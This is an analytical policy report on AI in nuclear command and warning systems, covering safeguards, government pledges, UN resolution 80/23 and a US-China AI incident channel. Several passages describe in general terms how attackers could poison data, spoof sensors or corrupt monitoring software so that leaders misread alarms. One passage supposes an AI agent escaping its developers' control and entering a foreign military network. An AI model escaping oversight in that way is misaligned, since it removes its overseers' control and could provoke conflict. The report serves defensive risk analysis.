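Proposals for crisis communication range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message to a foreign counterpart to a hotline linking the American, Russian and Chinese leaders. A call can prevent retaliation for an attack that is not happening, but a denial alone is weak evidence, since a guilty government would also deny the attack. The caller needs to offer something the other side can check within minutes, such as a reason to look again at the supposed launch site. Wehsener and colleagues also propose a joint centre to investigate who was behind cyberattacks on AI. Of their measures, this is the best suited to an outsider who wants two states to blame each other, though the investigators would probably need far longer than a missile's flight time.

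The proposed training ranges from briefings within one department to regular international meetings of officials and researchers, and would cover how attackers can manipulate AI. It is cheap, and governments can start at once. But a leader who learns how easily data can mislead may doubt real alarms as well as false ones. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it.

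### Changes to the warning system itself

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a roundtable the organisation held in Washington on 27 February 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology, paid for the event. The 30 participants included officials, congressional staff, academics and AI specialists. Like the players in the IST study, they discussed technical and procedural protections as well as diplomacy.

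The ratings below follow from how each safeguard works. No experiment has tested them.

| Safeguard | False alarm believed | Real alarm dismissed | Paralysis by doubt | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent warning channel | Strong protection | Strong, if someone watches it | Strong | Little effect |
| Records of where data came from | Some | Some | Some | Little effect |
| Adversarial testing | Some | Some, if testers try to hide attacks | Little effect | Little effect |
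| Fallback without AI | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| More time to decide | Strong, if leaders use it to check | Some | Some | Depends on how leaders gain the time |

**Independent channels.** In the worked example on shared data, officers who could read both sensors directly regained nearly all the confidence they had lost because of the corrupted fusion software. Direct reading requires separate lines and displays, and people who can interpret raw readings. Planners looking for savings may see these as duplication. The channels can also lose their independence unnoticed if, years later, engineers install the same contractor's software on both. Participants in the IST study wanted federal research on reducing dependence on single sources of data, which would support this safeguard.

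A record of origin can show which sensor or office produced a piece of data and who has changed it since. Wehsener and colleagues report support for standards on tools that prove this history. If AI assistants summarised and passed on a report of a missile strike invented for an exercise, such a record could keep the exercise label attached. It would also help engineers find the last clean copy of poisoned training data. But it would not expose a false reading from a spoofed radar, because the reading would still come from a genuine radar. The records would also need to work across more than 200 American systems, some of them very old, and with data from allies and commercial satellites.

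**Adversarial testing.** A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Wehsener and colleagues found that too few red teams were working on AI, and one technical participant described red teams as an admission that certification will never be enough to make AI safe. Red teams will not be enough either. Suppose a system has 20 separate weaknesses and a very good team has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and an attacker needs only one that it missed. The team also has to repeat its work after every software update. Its report is dangerous too, because anyone who stole it would have a list of weaknesses that engineers might not yet have repaired.

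**Fallback without AI.** If leaders suspect the AI, they can switch to rule-based software and human analysis. This protects mainly against paralysis, because leaders still have usable information. It also gives them less reason to hand authority to local commanders. The United States partly has such a fallback already, because much of its nuclear command system is too old to run modern AI, but modernisation will remove it unless someone pays to keep it. People must also practise using the fallback. Participants in the roundtable feared that officers who relied on AI would lose skills and panic when it failed. An attacker might also exploit the fallback by planting obvious signs of tampering, so that officers switch off a working AI system just before a real attack.

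Participants in the IST study wanted AI to give leaders more time for decisions, so that they could check for errors and deception. The roundtable's participants noted that faster analysis could instead shorten that time by encouraging everyone to decide sooner. Any time that software saves protects leaders only if they use it for checking.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time, including changes of doctrine. A government could, for example, decide to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory, rather than on warning alone. Even a convincing false alarm could then no longer directly start a nuclear war. However, the government might lose its land-based missiles in an attack, and its leaders might not survive to give the order. A government worried about that might delegate launch authority in advance, which would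 create another way for a nuclear war to start.

### What governments have promised

| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
| British and French affirmation | Actions critical to informing and carrying out sovereign decisions | Political pledge |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the president's decision | Law, but worded as a statement of policy |
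| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Does not bind states |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Alerts about AI incidents | Political agreement |

The American and Chinese pledge followed unpromising talks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still reached an agreement in Peru that November, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal".

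*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes the two governments as promising to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That promise is much narrower than the agreement the newspaper reports, which was to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The governments could keep their promise while using AI in every sensor, briefing and list of options that leads up to the decision.

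Britain and France go further in wording the Assembly also quotes, promising human control and involvement for all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" covers warning and advice, where deception would enter. But an analyst who approves a summary of corrupted data is involved in informing the decision, and the wording does not require anyone to check the summary against another source.

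The US Congress wrote its position on AI and nuclear safeguards into section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's central sentence, under which AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The sentence mentions how weapons function, validating messages from command authorities, and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

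This directly addresses a forged launch order but not a forged warning, because all three items concern what happens after the president has decided. A president who believed a false warning of attack could give an order that satisfied all three.

AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's official title as a "Sense of Congress", a form that Congress generally uses to state a view rather than impose an enforceable duty. The provision is also worded with "should", so Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop it, goes too far in claiming in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures AI will strengthen human decision-making. Strategic Command's assurance to Congress in 2025 that AI would support decisions under human control has even less legal force, since a later commander or president could change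 the policy.

A firmer rule was still only a proposal in 2026. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a March summary from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. In July, a Senate panel approved rules on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the next defence act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A ban like Slotkin's would stop the Pentagon from delegating a launch to a machine, but it would do little about a misled president.

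Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapons state supported it.

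The UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Britain, France and the United States had already made similar promises, so their votes do not show that they reject human control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation had objected to another resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime". The same reasoning probably explains its vote on nuclear command.

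In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly warns that "exploitation or intrusion" could produce misleading outputs and lead to unintended nuclear use. The remedy is again human control, along with a call for confidence-building measures, and the Assembly asks for nothing specific on poisoned data or independent warning. Mennesson and Harjani see the resolution's main value in the continuing discussion it sets up, and the Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more sceptical, citing great-power rivalry and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

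### The US-China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, neither of which defines an incident. The texts are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

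Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

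If an American AI agent escaped its developers' control and entered a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might mistake the intrusion for preparation for a strike. A prompt warning from Washington through the channel could give them another explanation. The channel is much less useful against deliberate deception, because a state that had broken in on purpose could report the attack as an accident, and a third party would not report anything. Russia, India and Pakistan are not part of the arrangement.

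Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. A separate meeting that included Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would cover many more decisions than the 2024 pledge, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and Bessent was giving his own account in a television interview.

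EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted just before the summit that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The announcements from Shenzhen did not settle either point. Going into December 2026, the public record showed an agreement to create a channel but no sign that anyone had used it. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

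### Whether human control is enough

Nearly all these commitments require a person to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. That requirement alone does not protect against deception, because the person may see only what the corrupted system shows.

An officer who has only a display to go on cannot tell a real attack from a forgery that looks exactly like one. If he is sceptical enough to reject nine out of ten forged alarms, he will also reject nine out of ten real ones. To reduce both errors, he needs information that the forger did not control.

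Defenders of human control can reply that human doubt has stopped false alarms, in the United States in 1979 and 1980 and probably in the Soviet Union in 1983. The American officers had a direct view of some of the sensors, which the imagined officer lacks. People also know things that are not on the display, such as whether an exercise is under way or whether the rival has any reason to attack today. A system that launched automatically would take account of these things only if its designers had thought of them.

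This is a good argument against automatic launch. It is a weaker argument that human control protects against manipulation, because a deceiver could wait for a crisis, when background knowledge would help leaders much less. How much protection a human provides depends on what that person can learn from sources outside the suspect system, and how quickly.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had promised human control, but that no one had agreed on what this meant in practice. Under one possible definition, the president would receive, for any attack, at least one assessment that had not passed through AI, but none of the pledges, laws or resolutions requires this.

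### AI as a defence

AI could also help expose deception. Roundtable participants suggested using it to verify identities and signals in communications, which might catch a forged order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that better detection could strengthen deterrence, provided governments manage dangers such as automation bias and software that attackers can exploit.

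A separate monitoring program may be most useful for catching missing warnings, which officers have no reason to suspect when looking at a screen that shows no threat. The program could compare the raw sensor readings with the combined picture every second and alert someone when a track had disappeared.

Looking for intruders in a network is harder because hostile events are rare. Suppose a program examines a million events a day, of which ten are hostile. It catches 99 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest. Analysts will receive about 1,000 false alerts a day and ten real ones, so 99 per cent of the alerts will be false. The rate of false alerts would have to fall a hundredfold before about half of the alerts were real. Until then, analysts could learn to ignore the alerts, which would help an intruder.

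Attackers can also target a program that checks other programs. If it shares data or code with the fusion software, an attacker might corrupt both at once, and leaders would take their agreement as confirmation. A sensible rule would let the checking program flag a warning as doubtful but never remove it from the screen. Even then, an attacker who made the program report tampering during a real attack could leave leaders unsure what to believe.

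Defensive AI is therefore most useful before a crisis, when analysts have days to investigate a suspicious file. The roundtable's speakers similarly saw less danger in AI in general when people can check its outputs without time pressure than when the outputs are meant to support a rapid decision.

### Whether American guidance is still missing

The Federation of American Scientists concluded from the roundtable that there was "no existing government guidance" to manage or limit future AI in nuclear command. This was wrong as worded, because section 1638 had been law for about two months. But participants knew of no process or metrics for deciding whether a particular AI tool should enter the system, or whether a solution without AI would do the job at lower risk, and section 1638 doesn't provide them.

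On the public evidence, that gap remained in 2026. Hays found in January that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points. The organisation has separately proposed a risk assessment framework, much like what participants had found missing, to bodies including Strategic Command and the Pentagon's office for nuclear deterrence policy. Classified rules may exist, but participants in an unclassified roundtable could not have discussed them.

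The Federation of American Scientists drew recommendations from the roundtable, starting with explicit criteria for judging proposals. They would also bar AI from the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. The modernisation of American nuclear command is still at an early stage, so designers can include a separate line from a radar to a command post fairly cheaply now. Adding one after contractors have built everything around a single fused picture would probably cost much more.
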